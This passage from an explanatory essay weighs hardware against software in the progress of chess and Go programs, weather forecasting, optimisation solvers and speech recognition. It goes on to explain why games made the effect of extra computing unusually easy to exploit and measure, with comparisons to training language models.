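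His complaint weakens the argument from champions, since which programs won depended partly on what programmers chose to work on. If most of them worked on speed because the next tournament rewarded it, the fastest machine would usually win even if a better search method remained undiscovered.

McCarthy expected known techniques and faster hardware, probably with special chess circuits, to beat the world champion within ten years, and Deep Blue did so after eight. But he also thought the gap between human and computer search was so large that "factors of thousands and even millions" in efficiency remained to be found. He proposed contests in which programs would analyse difficult positions, and the program that found the answers after examining the fewest positions would win.

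He seems to have been right about the size of the gap, since Stockfish 8 needs perhaps 230,000 times fewer positions per move than Deep Blue. More ideas would have helped chess programs in 1989, but some of the later ones could not have been developed until computers were fast enough for mass testing.

Just before Deep Blue's victory, Marsland and Björnsson also complained, in *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (1997), that programmers had put most of their effort into search and largely neglected chess knowledge. Because each extra ply helped less than the one before, they expected work to shift towards knowledge and tools that would extract it automatically from large databases. The shift came with Stockfish's neural networks, but it did not reduce the need for computing power.

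### Hardware and software shares

Grace estimated how much of the progress up to 2013 came from faster hardware and credited the rest to software. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year for three decades. She attributed roughly half the gains in both games to hardware, though she calls the chess estimates "very noisy".

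Two of Grace's checks show why these estimates are noisy. David Levy and Newborn had found that the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed between 1978 and 1989, the same as Belle gained per ply in self-play. Grace points out that this leaves almost no gain from better software, which she finds implausible. Hitech's gain of 263 points in those years, with no increase in speed, supports her view.

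Grace's other check uses a Swedish rating list that changed its computers in 2008. The new ones had twice the processor speed, four times as many processor cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the programs gained 120 points on average. From separate comparisons, she estimated that each doubling of cores was worth 30 to 60 points and the new operating system about 30. That leaves at most 30 points for doubling the processor speed, half of what programmers usually assumed.

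The three attempts to divide the credit in chess give different answers, partly because they cover different years:

| Study | Years | Method | Share from computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Thompson and colleagues | 1957 to 2019 | Regression across programs | 88% |
| Grace | About 1970 to 2013 | Estimated hardware gain, with the rest to software | About half |
| *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | 2013 to 2021 | Two versions of Stockfish at different speeds | 30% to 50% |

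Only *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* changed the program and the speed separately, so its estimate is the most direct. But it provides little evidence about the period from Belle to Deep Blue, when speed increased much more quickly.

### Other fields before deep learning

Games are the clearest case of computing power limiting progress only if the evidence from other fields is weaker or less clear. Several other fields have usable figures from before deep learning.

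**Weather forecasting** depends heavily on computing. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how the air in each affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. The European weather centre shrank its blocks from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, which by that rule takes nearly 13,000 times the computing power. In the United States, the average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the weather agency's computing power was associated with a drop in error of a third of a degree, and that computing power accounted for 94% of the variation in the error of three-day forecasts.

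The shared trend is as much of a problem here as in chess. At the agency's rate of growth, the regression attributes 2.7 of the 2.8 degrees to computers, which leaves almost nothing for satellites, weather balloons, radar or better equations. In the test on first differences, the link holds for three-day forecasts but not for forecasts of four to seven days. The agency could test speed directly by giving a calculation that must finish in one hour two hours to run, but the study cites such tests without giving results.

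**Linear programming** separates the effects of hardware and software much better. It finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply several shops from several warehouses. Grace quotes figures from Robert Bixby, a developer of such software, that by 2004 better algorithms had made one class of these problems 3,300 times as fast to solve, and better hardware had made them 1,600 times as fast. These gains equal 11.7 doublings from software and 10.6 from hardware, which can be compared directly, without converting doublings into rating points at a rate that changes with playing strength. But Bixby's figures come without a starting year or details of which problems were solved, and Grace warns that people tend to publicise the cases with the fastest progress.

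**Integer programming** is the harder version, where some quantities must be whole numbers because, for example, a company cannot send half a truck. Developers tested successive versions of one program, CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 practical problems, apparently all on the same computer. Grace estimates that the program's speed roughly doubled every year, for about 16 doublings. Computers that doubled in speed every 18 months to two years would have added 8 to 11. The test probably favours newer versions, because it leaves out problems that had become too easy. Even allowing for that, better methods sped up solving at least as much as faster computers did.

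**SAT solving** means checking whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula. Engineers use it for tasks such as checking chip designs. In competitions between 2007 and 2011, with every program on the same hardware, the best solving times fell by 5% to 15% a year. A computer that doubles in speed every two years cuts the time by 29% a year, so hardware contributed more over that short period. Earlier progress was much more sudden. One formula took 311 seconds with the best solver of 1994 and 0.02 seconds with a solver from 1996. That is a gain of nearly 14 doublings, which faster computers could not have produced in two years. The person who collected these examples chose them to show fast progress, so they illustrate how much an idea can speed up solving rather than the usual rate of progress.

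**Speech recognition** is one of Sutton's main examples. In a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency, statistical methods that used more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The figures Grace collected for later years concern a third input, recorded speech. Two studies, from 2000 and 2002, found that errors in transcribing news broadcasts fell by a constant amount each time the training recordings grew by the same factor. According to one extrapolation, perfect transcription would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings (68 to 1,140 years). More recordings also take more computing to process, so we can't tell from these figures whether recordings or computing was the limit.

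| Field | Cleanest evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Two versions of Stockfish at several speeds | Software 5 doublings, hardware 3 | One program, short games |
| Weather | Regression on computing power | A third of a degree per tenfold increase | Observations improved too |
| Linear programming | Separate speed-ups for algorithms and machines | Software 11.7 doublings, hardware 10.6 | Unnamed problems and period |
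| Integer programming | 1,852 problems, apparently on one computer | Software about 16 doublings in 16 years | Problems may favour newer versions |
| SAT solving | Competitions on fixed hardware | 5% to 15% less time each year | Only four years |
| Speech | Errors against hours of recordings | Steady gain for each multiple of data | Computing not varied separately |

Games provide the best evidence on how much a program gains from speed, because only games researchers played hundreds of thousands of test games in which nothing else changed. Integer programming has better evidence than games on how much the programs improved. The figures don't show that computing power was clearly more important than ideas in any of these fields, except perhaps weather forecasting, where they separate the two least well.

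### What made games unusual

Several features of chess and Go made it easy to use extra computing power and to measure its effect. Other fields share some of these features.

The rules of Go are exact, so a computer can play a whole game without any contact with the world, and computing power can produce as much practice as a program needs. Linear programming and SAT problems are also fully specified in advance. Weather forecasters know the equations of the atmosphere, but small errors in the starting measurements grow into large errors in the forecast, so they have to run the calculation 50 to 100 times with slightly different starting points. No one can simulate most of what people ask a language model to do, such as giving useful advice. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a computer can often check a proof or run a program.

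Every chess game has a clear result, so Stockfish's developers can detect tiny improvements by playing many short games. Weather forecasters also get a clear answer, but they have to wait for the weather. Translation has no single right answer, because a sentence has many good translations. By 2025 several developers were training language models on problems whose answers a program can check, which gives that part of the work something close to the result of a game. For an essay or a business plan, developers still need the judgement of a person or another model.

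Testing an idea for training a large language model can mean training another model, so the same research effort may allow far fewer tests than in chess. This matters when people apply results from chess to AI research as a whole, as the economic model *GATE* partly does.

**Programs can learn games without outside data.** AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, though the earlier Deep Blue and first AlphaGo used records of human games. A weather forecast depends on more than 10,000 surface stations, 7,000 ships and many satellites, and faster computers cannot replace a missing measurement. Speech recognition needed recordings. A language model learns first from text that people have written, so its developers need more text, or good substitutes for it, as well as more computing power.

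The Elo scale is a steady measure of progress because programs that pass the best human can go on playing each other. It is far from perfect, since draws compress it and each pool of players has its own scale. Weather forecasters have an equally steady measure in degrees of error. In other fields, the choice of measure can decide whether progress seems to speed up or slow down. Grace illustrates this with a chess program that repeatedly doubles in speed. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially, its rating rises in a straight line, and its search depth grows only with the logarithm of its speed.

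Test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. SAT competitions publish their problems, so programmers can tune their solvers to them, and by 2010 critics of language research thought that programs for analysing grammar were being fitted to a few standard collections of text. The same problem can arise with language models when test questions appear in their training text. Even the lottery yardstick that *When Agents Slow Down* applies to open-ended tasks needs a score for each attempt, and outside games someone has to design that score.

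Games are not especially unusual in how well their work divides among processors. Alpha-beta search divides poorly, as Deep Blue's 480 chips showed. Monte Carlo tree search divides better, and self-play for training divides almost perfectly because each game is independent. Much scientific computing divides at least as well as alpha-beta search. Folding@home, for example, spread its protein calculations over about 100,000 processors. Developers also train language models on many processors. When a trained model is used, it writes each word after the ones before it, so extra processors help less with one long answer than with many separate attempts. Separate attempts help only if someone can tell which one is best, and in chess or Go the rules settle that at the end of the game.
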